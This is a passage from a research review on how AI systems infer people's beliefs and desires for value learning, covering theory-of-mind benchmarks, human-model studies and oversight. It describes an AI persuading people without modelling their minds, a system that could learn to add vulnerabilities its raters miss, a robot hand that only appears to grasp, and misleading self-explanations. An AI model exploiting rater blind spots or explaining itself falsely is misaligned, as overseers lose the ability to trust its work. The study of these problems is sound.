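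Much less is known about desires. *CoSToM* (2026) describes a way to look for them along with beliefs and intentions. The method takes activations from one copy of a language model as it reads a dialogue and inserts them into a second copy, which then answers questions about the speakers' mental states. This avoids training a separate probe for each state, but it makes the problem with complicated probes worse, because the second copy could work out what a speaker wants from a record of what was said, even if the first copy had not done so.

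### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A value-learning system needs to connect what people believe with what they do. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this connection with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and whether paying was reasonable. They avoided words such as "sees" and "believes", which might alert a model that the question is about someone's mind. These are some of the scores from the revised version of the paper, where guessing would give 50%:

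| Model | What the person knows | What they will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Almost every model answered correctly that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but many then predicted that she would report it. Guessing between two possible answers would score about 50%, so a score of 10% means the models were consistently basing their predictions on what the reader knows.

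A value learner that made this mistake would infer from Mary's purchase that she doesn't mind mould, even though it would have answered correctly if asked what she knew.

Asking the models to think step by step helped only somewhat. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would keep away "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, although nothing in the story would make anyone suspect it.

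Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew worked much better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting actions rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score for judging them rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on actions but only to 42.2% on judgements. These models could evidently use a character's ignorance to predict an action once that ignorance was stated, but they often didn't do so without the reminder.

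The newest model in the table, GPT-5, is from 2025, so the scores don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do. They may well do better, but this skill has not always improved along with general ability, as GPT-5 did worse than the older o1-preview on both of the harder questions.

### Persuading a program and persuading people

Gu and colleagues' models read about people but didn't interact with them. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could find out what someone believes and wants, then use that to persuade them. A persuader had to get a target to choose one of three proposals, each with effects on three things the target might like or dislike. The persuader knew all nine effects, but the target didn't know four of them.

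In one game, the persuader wants proposal A and the target initially prefers C. If the target learns that A will speed up the development of language models, which it likes, and that C will make them less safe, it will switch to A. But if the persuader also mentions the advantages of B, the target will choose B. The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about others. Someone who revealed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would succeed with probability

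P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the two facts that spoil the plan, and the second is the chance of then including both needed facts. Their product peaks at about 7.5%, when n = 6.

In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the others, the persuader had to ask or work it out. Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target. The first was a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and changed its mind only when the facts justified it. In the second experiment, people played the target with values that the researchers had assigned to them, and in the third they used their own. The persuaders were either people or OpenAI's o3, and these were their success rates:

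| Target | People, states hidden | o3, states hidden | People, states shown | o3, states shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and valued, it did no better than chance. It asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts per game on average, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. With human targets, o3 succeeded more often than human persuaders throughout, but the difference was statistically significant only when the persuader could see the target's mental states. The 94% comes from only 18 games, because the researchers excluded the many games in which the target's first choice did not fit their values.

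o3 did not succeed with people by questioning them more carefully. When the states were hidden in the second experiment, it asked 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time, compared with 51% for the people. Human persuaders' conversations would also have worked on the program only 2% of the time. People volunteered information, and could give way when two proposals suited them equally well, whereas the program stuck to its earlier choice. In the second experiment, they almost never ended up with a worse option than the program would have chosen. In the third, o3 could also try to change what they valued. This ability to persuade without understanding is a risk in itself, but it also means that success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind.

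### Causes and associations

Moore and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two kinds of theory of mind. Someone with a *causal* theory of mind understands that mental states cause behaviour, so they can plan to change what a person does by changing what that person believes. An *associative* theory of mind only links signs of a mental state to the behaviour that usually follows. For example, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them predicts where someone will search, without any mention of belief. Moore and colleagues suggest that people have both kinds and that o3 has only the associative kind.

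This goes further than the evidence. When o3 could see the program's knowledge and values, it worked out which facts to reveal and which to withhold, and succeeded about three times as often as people. Moore and colleagues reply that it could have relied on the heuristic that targets endorse whatever best satisfies their preferences. But that heuristic is very close to Churchland's law that people do what they believe will get them what they want, so if following it is merely associative, much of folk psychology is too.

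The clearer difference is between using information about a mind and seeking it. Moore and colleagues accept that o3 may have failed to seek it because it plans poorly or loses track of information. The program's unhelpful replies may also have confused a model trained mostly on cooperative conversation. The failure matters for value learning whatever its cause, because a system that has to learn what people want always starts without knowing their mental states.

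An earlier study by the same group found a similar weakness in o1-preview. Because o3 dates from April 2025, its failure is weak evidence about the latest models. Sahin and colleagues cite another test, a word game called Decrypto, in which players have to consider what their teammates and opponents know. Lupu and colleagues (2026) found that language models played it worse than both people and simple programs based on word similarity.

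### Learned, but only partly used

On this evidence, language models have learned something close to the category of belief but use it only some of the time. Imitation of how people talk can't easily explain why copying a few activations changes "coffee" to "beer", or why removing a few makes a model unable to report Anna's view. But the models haven't fully learned how beliefs lead to action, because they still need reminding that Mary can't see through a can of Pringles.

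The training data may explain the gap. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that Vafa and colleagues trained on taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but their predictions implied a map full of impossible streets, and they did badly when a ride included an unlikely detour. In the same research, a network trained on random Othello games represented the board coherently, while one trained on championship games did not. Sensible rides and expert games cover only a small part of what is possible. Stories may have the same limitation, since writers rarely mention a detail such as mouldy crisps unless a character will discover it.

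Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that models may use what they have learned about minds only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. The effect of Gu and colleagues' reminders fits this explanation well. A better test would be to alter a model's representation of another player's beliefs during a cooperative game such as Hanabi, without asking the model about beliefs, and see whether the model played differently. As far as van Duijn and colleagues know, nobody has done this.

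Even a clear success would leave the harder half of the problem unsolved. Researchers can train a probe for belief because a story's author decides what Noor saw, so they know the right answer. They could do the same for a fictional smoker's desires if the author says that he wants to quit. For a real smoker whose words and actions conflict, somebody would first have to decide whether to label him as wanting to quit.

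## Which kind of model does better on the same task?

Most direct comparisons of belief–desire models with black boxes use simulated people who follow rules that the researchers wrote, because the researchers then know for certain what each person believes and wants. This makes the scoring exact, but it also gives an advantage to any model whose assumptions match those rules.

### Merging in front of a simulated driver

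*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction; Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot car on a three-lane road. The robot starts in the middle lane, ahead of a car with a simulated human driver. Two trucks further on block the middle and right lanes, so the robot has to move left. It gets the most reward by merging in front of the human, which works only if the human slows down to make room. A robot that doesn't expect the human to slow down will wait for the human to pass and lose time.

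The researchers compared three kinds of robot:

- One used a reward-based model, which assumes that the driver wants to avoid other cars, keep to a lane, make progress, drive smoothly and stay on the road. The robot has to learn only how much weight the driver gives to each.
- Another used a black-box predictor, a neural network that forecasts the driver's moves from the recent movements of both cars and the robot's plan.
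- The last had no human model and learned by trial and error which of its own actions earned reward.

The reward-based model has variables for desires but none for beliefs, and it assumes the driver sees everything, including the robot's plans. In the main test, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the model assumed, so the result is an upper bound on how much such a model could help.

Both human models began with recordings of the human driving alone. The robot with the reward-based model merged in front of the human from the start, because the reward learned from the recordings gave some weight to avoiding collisions, and a driver who wants to avoid collisions will brake for a car that pulls in. The black-box model had data only from a driver with nobody to react to, so it predicted that the robot's plans would not affect what the human did.

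More data did not necessarily help the black box. Swamy and colleagues gave it recordings of the human near a robot that drove at constant speed, and then let it collect data from its own driving. Neither improved its performance, because the robot never tried to merge in front and so the data had no examples of the driver giving way. The black box matched the reward-based model only when the researchers added data from a robot that already drove in the best way around this particular human, a method they call idealised exploration. Even then it needed about ten times as much data. The robot with no human model used several orders of magnitude more and never came close to matching them.

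Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver to break the reward-based model's assumptions. Some drivers had blind spots, looked only one step ahead, or swerved at the slightest sign that the robot was coming over. Others turned and accelerated less sharply, disliked having a car in their blind spot, or panicked and stopped when a car came close behind. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot. The reward-based model did better at first with all of them. Given enough data, the black box matched it in most cases but did not surpass it.

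Swamy and colleagues warn that this was not because the reward-based model predicted better. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead. With the aggressive driver, the reward-based model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, so the planner merged in front. An accurate prediction would have made merging look like a bad idea over those few steps, although it led to more reward over the whole drive. The model's and planner's errors cancelled out here, but in other settings they might add up. The researchers expect a black-box model with enough of the right data to do better in general. They had abandoned an earlier version of the task, in which the robot came up behind a driver to make them move over, because almost any prediction led to the right plan.

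They also tested transfer by training the models on the original driver and then using them with the altered ones. The reward-based model did better with the aggressive driver, the driver with blind spots and the slower drivers. Part of this was luck too, because the model kept predicting that merging would work, and slow drivers are easy to merge in front of. Two of the altered drivers behaved so much like the original that both models did as well as before.

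The study supports the claim that a model with roughly the right structure needs less data and performs better in situations outside its training data. It gives less support to using such models for value learning, because the robot used the driver's goals only to predict the driver, and the researchers scored the robot on its own reward. The aggressive driver wanted to stay ahead, so every successful merge would have been a failure for a robot meant to serve that driver.

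### Twenty-four places to go

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, built a network with both kinds of label. Their simulated pedestrians visit 24 places in six categories, such as food, study and exercise. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and a list of the places they believe are open. All the places are open, but a pedestrian may wrongly believe that up to five are closed. On each trip, they pick a category, choose a place in it that they believe is open, and walk there by nearly the shortest route. The network predicts the destination from part of the route.

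The network uses ten of the pedestrian's other trips to estimate how much they like each place. It combines these with five recent trips to estimate which places they think are open, since someone who has stopped going to their usual café may think it has closed. The last stage of the network receives only these estimates, as 48 labelled numbers, and a summary of the current route. This is only a partial bottleneck because the route summary has no labels.

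Doering and colleagues compared the network with five alternatives. The most informative alternative has the same inputs and learns from the same belief and desire labels, but its last stage reads unlabelled summaries of the other trips instead of the labelled numbers. Any difference in their results is therefore due to the bottleneck, not the labels. The table shows how often each model's top guess was right. "New people" are pedestrians whose trips were not in the training data.

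| Model | Known people, half the route seen | New people, half seen | New people, 90% seen | New people with new sets of false beliefs, half seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12.3% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Network, current route only | 28.0% | 26.5% | 50.6% | 27.5% |
| Network, current route and other trips | 31.5% | 28.8% | 45.2% | 28.3% |
| The same, trained with belief and desire labels | 31.5% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.8% |
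| The same labels and a bottleneck | 36.3% | 36.1% | 60.4% | 38.0% |
| Inverse planning, told how people choose routes | 34.8% | 40.4% | 71.3% | 39.8% |

The last row shows a simple version of Bayesian theory of mind that starts from past visits and has built into it the fact that people take nearly the shortest route. Doering and colleagues treat it as an approximate upper limit. The network with the bottleneck did best of the networks in all four columns and beat the network with the same labels by 5 to 14 points.

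This lead reversed in a robustness check, for which Doering and colleagues trained each network five times instead of the three used for the main results. The network without the bottleneck averaged 25.3% and the one with it 19.6%, and the bottleneck's results varied more from run to run. When the researchers gave the pedestrians many more false beliefs, the two networks were nearly level, at 30.2% and 30.5%. They conclude that the bottleneck is competitive, without claiming that it predicts better, which seems right given the reversal.

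The belief labels contributed very little to prediction. A version with no belief channel came within one point of the full network, while a version with no desire channel did much worse. The network was also poor at inferring beliefs. It correctly classified 76% of them as "open" or "closed", but the pedestrians believed that about 86% of the places were open, so a program that labeled every belief "open" would have scored higher. The network did correctly identify some of the "closed" beliefs, all of which that program would have missed.

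Doering and colleagues then edited the labelled numbers to see how the predictions changed. When they replaced a person's desires with an artificial set directed at a single category, the probability of a destination in that category rose by about 34 percentage points. With a more typical set of desires for the category, it rose by about 15 points. When they changed the network's estimate so that the person believed their actual destination was closed, its probability fell by only 1.5 points for known people and 2.4 for new ones. Nobody in the simulation walks to a place they believe is closed, so the probability should have fallen to zero. The network had not learned how the variable labelled "belief" should affect its predictions.

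The researchers also used the simulator to determine where a person with the edited beliefs or desires would go. That place was the network's top prediction in 6–22% of cases, depending on the setting, and among the network's top five in 33–47%. Five places chosen at random would include the right one 21% of the time.

These results come from simulated people who were programmed with beliefs and desires, and from a network that learned the categories from correct labels. Doering and colleagues say that if behaviour does not have this structure, there is nothing well defined for the network to infer. Their study shows that a network can at least partly learn to use these categories when they are true of the people and the network is given correct labels. Records of real people's movements have no such labels, so Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence. For example, if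 a commuter changes route only after the railway announces a closure, the timing suggests when the commuter learned of it.

### Beliefs that nobody labelled

Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, treated beliefs as hidden variables, so they didn't need labels. They used surveys of people who had lived through wildfires in California and Colorado. The surveys recorded what people noticed as the fire approached, what they did at each step, and whether they eventually left.

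The method gives each person six yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger" and "I might be injured". At each step, a language model processes the latest information along with each possible earlier belief. A trained program turns the language model's internal activations into a score φᵢ for each belief and a score φᵢⱼ for each pair of beliefs. The probability of a whole combination b is

P(b) ∝ exp(Σ φᵢ(bᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(bᵢ, bⱼ)).

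The pair scores let one belief make another more or less likely. Six beliefs have only 64 combinations, so the program can check them all. It then predicts the person's action from the probabilities of the beliefs. During training, it adjusts the scores so that the beliefs explain what people did, without using what they said they believed.

With the language model Qwen3-32B, the method correctly predicted 92% of people's intermediate actions, from four options each, and 95% of their final decisions. AutoToM, the program that chooses its own mental variables, scored 38% and 77%. The language model on its own scored 31% and 69%, and it would also have scored 69% on final decisions by giving everyone the same answer. People had also rated their own beliefs in the surveys, and the method's estimates matched these ratings better than the other methods' did for most of the six beliefs. On the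 SimpleToM stories, which include Mary and the mouldy crisps, the method correctly predicted at least 93% of the actions with every language model that Chen and colleagues tried.

This is the best evidence so far that modelling beliefs can help predict what real people do in a serious situation. However, the comparison did not include a network trained on the same actions without belief variables. AutoToM and the unaided language model were not trained on the evacuees' behaviour, so training may account for much of the gain.

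The method also needs information beyond behaviour to determine what its variables mean. If the program swapped "yes" and "no" for one of the beliefs throughout, it could predict the same actions. Chen and colleagues prevent this by tying each variable to the language model's understanding of the words. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner and reward raise the same problem for desires, and solving it also requires knowledge that behaviour can't supply.

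The model has no variables for what people want. One person may stay because she thinks the fire will miss her house, and another because she won't leave her horses. A helper who knew only their beliefs about danger could not tell whether to send better information or a horse trailer.

### Scripts, habits and mixtures

Much everyday behaviour may be predictable without modelling a person's goals or beliefs. You can predict that a pedestrian will wait for the green light without knowing where they are going or what they think. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a method called ROTE. A language model takes someone's first few moves and writes many short Python programs that might have produced them. ROTE then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predicted the moves correctly. Each program gives its predicted action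 a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. If ε is 0.1 and there are five possible actions, a program that gets one move wrong becomes 36 times less likely relative to one that gets it right.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with a network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model that predicted the next move directly, and AutoToM. They used a simulated household and a game about moving coloured blocks. ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the alternatives. It also predicted real people's moves in the block game better than any of them, and about as well as human observers did.

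This counts against the assumption that a system has to infer beliefs and desires to predict someone from a few observations. But the characters in the simulated part of the block game were short programs written by the researchers, which favours ROTE much as Doering and colleagues' pedestrians favour belief and desire labels. The test with real players is more convincing because their behaviour wasn't programmed. AutoToM also had to use fairly small language models, with 8 to 16 billion parameters, and might do better with stronger ones.

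ROTE is not designed to infer values. The program "After dinner, light a cigarette" would predict the smoker's behavior very well without showing whether he wants to stop. Some programs contain something like a goal, such as finding all the green blocks, but the method cannot distinguish a goal someone cares about from a routine they merely follow.

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), the model of people that produced the best AI assistants combined planning with imitation. Each assistant helps someone build a house in a game based on Minecraft. The person can see the plan of the house, but the assistant has to work it out from what the person does, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant learns by practising with a simulated partner. The researchers tried partners that planned for reward, partners that imitated recorded players, and partners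 that did both. Partners that only planned for reward produced the worst assistants.

The resulting assistant also worked with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions and rated it almost as helpful as an expert human. When it built a wall too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the others at that height. This kind of model represents what the person wants, here the plan of the house, separately from how people go about getting it, which it learns from data. However, the researchers gave the players their plans, so nobody had to decide whether a player really wanted the house.

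### How a wrong model distorts the values

In most of these studies, researchers scored models on predictions or on success at a task. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a mistaken model of the human, Steinhardt and Evans show that such scores can favour the wrong account of what someone wants. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work would be right on 99% of the days. A model that includes the person's real goal could be right every day, but would score lower if it made a few small errors about how the person pursues that goal. The difference would become obvious only if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model would predict that the person will ignore the shortcut.

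A more detailed account of someone's actions might expose the mistake, because a person working towards a goal probably works differently from one who enjoys the task. Steinhardt and Evans consider this a reasonable objection, but they point to language modelling as evidence that a model with the right structure can still predict less accurately. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet models that treated text as a simple sequence predicted the next word better.

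They also simulated Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. One model assumed she was rational apart from random noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now treated all her behaviour as noise. A model that allowed for impatience never gave a high probability that she didn't care. A system that relied on the first model might have cancelled the paper on day seven.

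Skalse and Abate point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the most common human models are all wrong to some extent, so the question is again how much error value learning can tolerate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a slightly wrong model can lead to either slightly wrong values or very wrong ones.

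Hong and colleagues' negative result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed human model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who differs from the model by as little as you like, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct such a person by changing the probabilities only at the exact actions in the recording. A very narrow spike at one steering angle hardly changes how the person drives overall, but it can completely change which reward makes that recorded angle most likely. Real people are unlikely to be irrational at exactly the recorded actions.

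Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to reward. In particular, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π\* ‖ π̂)].

Here θ\* is the person's true reward, written as a list of numbers, and θ̂ is the inferred one. KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, in this case those of the person's actual choices, π\*, and those the model predicts for someone with the same reward, π̂. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Suppose c is 1 and someone takes the better of two routes 80% of the time, while the model predicts 70%. The KL divergence is about 0.026, so the average squared error is at most about 0.05, and the typical error is at most about 0.23 on the reward scale. Halving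 the divergence would halve the limit on the squared error.

Hong and colleagues found the same gradual relationship in simulations of people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control. They also collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The system had to infer where the landing pad was. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then moved the assumed human model step by step from expert play towards this imitation. The inferred position became steadily more accurate.

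This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that better psychology will improve value learning, but the guarantee is hard to use. It depends on how closely the model's behavior would match the person's if the model were given the person's true reward, which is what the system is trying to find out. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that accurate predictions don't show that this match is close. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct human model would single out one reward. In the landing game, the reward was clear because the players obviously wanted to reach the pad.

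### The door she didn't notice

A system can also infer the wrong values if the person was solving a simpler problem than it assumes. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes this person understands the lane markings might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

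Rane and colleagues tested the problem with mazes that represent a city. Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but in some of the mazes she can reach the bakery only through an unlocked building. If she treats every building as solid, she goes to the restaurant. The researchers simulated people who noticed the unlocked buildings and people who didn't, and gave two inference programs three trips by each person. One program assumed that the person saw the whole maze correctly, and inferred only what they wanted. The other inferred both what they wanted and whether they had noticed the unlocked buildings.

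The programs did equally well with people who noticed the openings. But when someone preferred the bakery, didn't notice the openings and reached it on only one trip in three, the program that inferred only wants was confident that they preferred fast food, while the other program correctly inferred that they preferred the bakery. Rane and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a system could lose by ignoring a person's simplified picture. The limit is proportional to the mismatch between the picture and reality, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. That factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so the potential loss is much greater when people plan far ahead.

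A hundred volunteers watched the same trips. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred the preference for the bakery, and in each of the other three cases at least 98% were right. The instructions had told them that some walkers might overlook the openings, so the result doesn't show that people would consider that possibility unprompted.

Rane and colleagues' maze study is better evidence for including belief variables than the prediction contests are. In Doering and colleagues' experiment, removing beliefs barely changed the accuracy of predictions. In the mazes, ignoring what the person had failed to notice reversed the inferred preference. The two results are compatible, because a false belief that rarely affects behaviour can completely change the meaning of the behaviour it does affect. But the maze program had to consider only one possible misunderstanding, which the researchers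 had supplied. Rane and colleagues accept that real situations have countless features that someone might overlook. Someone who doesn't apply for a benefit may not know it exists, may think they don't qualify, or may not want it.

### What nobody has tried on real people

No study described here has given a belief–desire model and a black box the same records of real people, let each make choices for those people, and compared the results with what the people wanted. Jha and colleagues predicted what real players did but did not infer what they valued. Chen and colleagues studied real evacuees, but their model had no variables for desires and they had no comparable black box. Laidlaw and colleagues came closest, since real players used their assistant, but they compared the human models only in simulation and set the players' goals themselves.

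Such an experiment could be small. Researchers could ask people to choose meals from a menu on which some descriptions are misleading, then have each system order for them from a different menu with accurate descriptions. The diners would taste both meals and say which they preferred, without knowing which system had chosen which. A black box that had learned only which dishes people order might repeat their mistakes, or it might have enough data on other diners to avoid them.

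The experiment would be harder to run on the smoker, because someone has to decide when to ask him which system served him better, and he might answer differently at breakfast than after dinner.

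## Do belief–desire models make AI systems easier to oversee?

Any system that acts for people will sometimes misjudge what they want, and someone then has to find and correct the mistake. Apart from how well they predict behavior, belief–desire models have the advantage of legibility, the degree to which a person can read, check and correct what a system represents. A reviewer who reads "she wants to stop treatment because she believes she is cured" can dispute either the desire or the belief without any training in machine learning.

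### The cancelled appointment

Suppose an AI assistant handles a hospital's appointments. Ruth, who is waiting for scan results, writes that she doesn't need to come in on Thursday. The assistant cancels her appointment, and a nurse reviews the decision.

If the assistant uses a belief–desire model, the nurse might see two entries: an 11% chance that Ruth thinks her scan was clear, and a 63% chance that she wants to stop treatment. The nurse knows that the hospital mistakenly sent Ruth a letter saying the scan was clear. The nurse corrects the first entry to 100%, and the second falls to 6%. The assistant restores the appointment and tells Ruth about the letter.

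These figures come from applying Bayes' rule to invented numbers. Suppose 5% of patients want to stop treatment, and 90% of those would send such a message. Of the patients who want treatment, 80% would send it if they thought their scan was clear, and 2% if they knew the results were still to come. The assistant initially assumed that only 1% of patients would wrongly think their scan was clear.

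The nurse can also find nothing to correct. If Ruth says she knows the results aren't back and has had enough of hospitals, the assistant was right about both her belief and her desire. The nurse may think Ruth is making a bad decision, but that is a disagreement about values, and changing the entry for what Ruth wants would make it false.

If the system is a black box, the nurse sees several thousand unlabeled activations. She can still reverse the cancellation, and developers can add it to the training data as an example of a bad decision. But the example doesn't show why the decision was bad, so the system might learn to check for misunderstandings, or it might learn to ignore patients who ask to stop treatment. The nurse also can't get a list of other patients who may have the same false belief.

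The nurse could ask the black box to explain itself in words. But Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that language models often give convincing but spurious explanations of their own output. A labelled variable is better than such an explanation only if the system uses it. When Doering and colleagues marked a place as closed in their network's belief variable, for example, the predicted chance of a visit there should have dropped to zero but fell only part of the way. The nurse also didn't learn about the letter from the legible model, which only gave her a way to use what she already knew.

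### Rating what seemed to happen

Separating beliefs from desires can also help developers interpret the ratings they use to train AI systems. In an early experiment by Amodei and colleagues, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. A system that takes such ratings at face value learns that people want the hand to be in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating the rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened.

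They describe behaviour by its features, which are properties that affect how good it is, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. The rater sees an observation o, such as a video, of the full behaviour ξ. Then

rating(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) × Rᵢ

value(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) × Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is how much the rater values feature i, εᵢ(o) is how strongly she believes it is present, and λᵢ(ξ) is the degree to which it is actually present. If she values a grasp at 10 and wrongly believes she has seen one, ε is 1 and λ is 0, so the rating is 10 and the true value is 0. Given ε, a system can solve for R from the ratings, then use R and λ to calculate the true value of any behaviour.

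Even a system that models a person's beliefs can't always infer a single answer about what she values. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a reviewer rates computer programs and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Suppose, with numbers added for illustration, that she gives this program 3 because it works. If she never notices a vulnerability in any program, her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities or loved them, and a system could learn to put more of them in. But if she also gives −7 to a program that works and has an obvious vulnerability, the system can infer that a vulnerability lowers a program's value to her by 10. It can then infer that the first program is worth −7 to her, although she gave it 3 and still hasn't noticed its vulnerability.

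In general, the ambiguity consists of every change to R that would alter the true value of some behaviour without changing any of the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that it disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features the rater believes she sees in different observations. In practice, she has to notice each important kind of fault some of the time, but not every time. Prior knowledge can also help. In an example about a child's taste in stories, the system normally needs ratings of four stories for four features, but three are enough if it knows that liking scary stories always goes with disliking moral lessons to the same degree.

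The result is theoretical and relies on strong assumptions. The main version requires that values add up, that the rater can give exact scores, and that her beliefs about everything she sees are known to the system. The last requirement is the hardest to meet, so Lang and Forré show that the system can use a different set of features from the rater's, as long as that set can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that hers allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own.

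Lang and Forré suggest using the neurons of a large, capable AI model as these features, which don't have to be categories that anyone would recognise. The model would process the full record of a behaviour to estimate λ. To estimate ε, it would process only what the rater saw, with a prompt to think like a typical human evaluator. An older, less capable version of the model could estimate ε instead, in the hope that it would miss the same things as the rater. They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal, because a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations in the same way.

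So a system could separate what people believe from what they value, and use that separation to interpret their ratings, even if no one could read either part. This supports the structure of belief–desire models more than their vocabulary. The kind of oversight the nurse carried out also needs labels that people can read.

### Labels that carry hidden information

A readable label is useful only if the variable represents what the label describes. Researchers have studied whether this holds in concept bottleneck models, which estimate labelled concepts from the data and then use those estimates to make a prediction. A belief–desire model with a bottleneck has the same design, with mental states as the concepts.

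In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) built a concept-learning model with two deliberately useless concepts. The model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers had removed all the fours and fives, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". Predictions based on those values should have been right 50% of the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

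This was possible because the first stage estimated probabilities rather than giving yes-or-no answers. For example, if nines get a 2% probability of being a four and zeros get 0.1%, the second stage can distinguish nines from zeros. Researchers call this leakage. Nobody had trained the first stage to detect odd numbers, so the extra information was a by-product of learning to recognize fours and fives.

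A variable labelled "thinks her scan was clear" could leak information in the same way. The nurse would see no meaningful difference between 11.2% and 11.4%, but the difference might depend on a patient's age, and a later stage could use it to cancel more of older patients' appointments.

Mahinpei and colleagues tried three obvious remedies, and none of them fully worked. The first was to train the two stages separately, as in the digit experiment. The second was to add an unlabelled variable to hold whatever the labels left out, but it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the labelled variables still contained information about it. The third was to make the variables uncorrelated with each other, but each still carried information about the others' concepts. Rounding every estimate to yes or no removes most of the room for unintended information, although a large enough set of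 yes-or-no variables can still carry some.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* defines leakage as the extra information that the estimates give about the outcome when the correct labels are already known. The 2024 paper writes this as

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the outcome, c the correct labels and ĉ the model's estimates. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains, measured here in bits. In the digit task, the correct labels leave one full bit of uncertainty, because half the digits are odd. Being right 69% of the time implies that the estimates reduced this to at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

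Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage for each concept. They take the information that the estimate gives about the outcome, subtract the information that the correct label gives, and divide by the total uncertainty. They calculate a similar score for each pair of concepts, to detect when one variable contains information about the other. Calculating these scores is harder than it looks from the formulas. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of a related measure depends on the type of classifier used to estimate it.

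Ordinary accuracy scores can miss leakage completely. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that each estimated the concepts and predicted the outcome with about 99% accuracy. They then replaced the estimated concepts with the correct ones, as a careful reviewer would. One model reached the highest possible accuracy, but the other fell 30 percentage points short of it because the correction had erased hidden information it needed.

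They also describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using labelled concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the labels covers. During training, the model may learn to store signs of spread in the variable for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that variable would also unknowingly change the model's estimate of spread.

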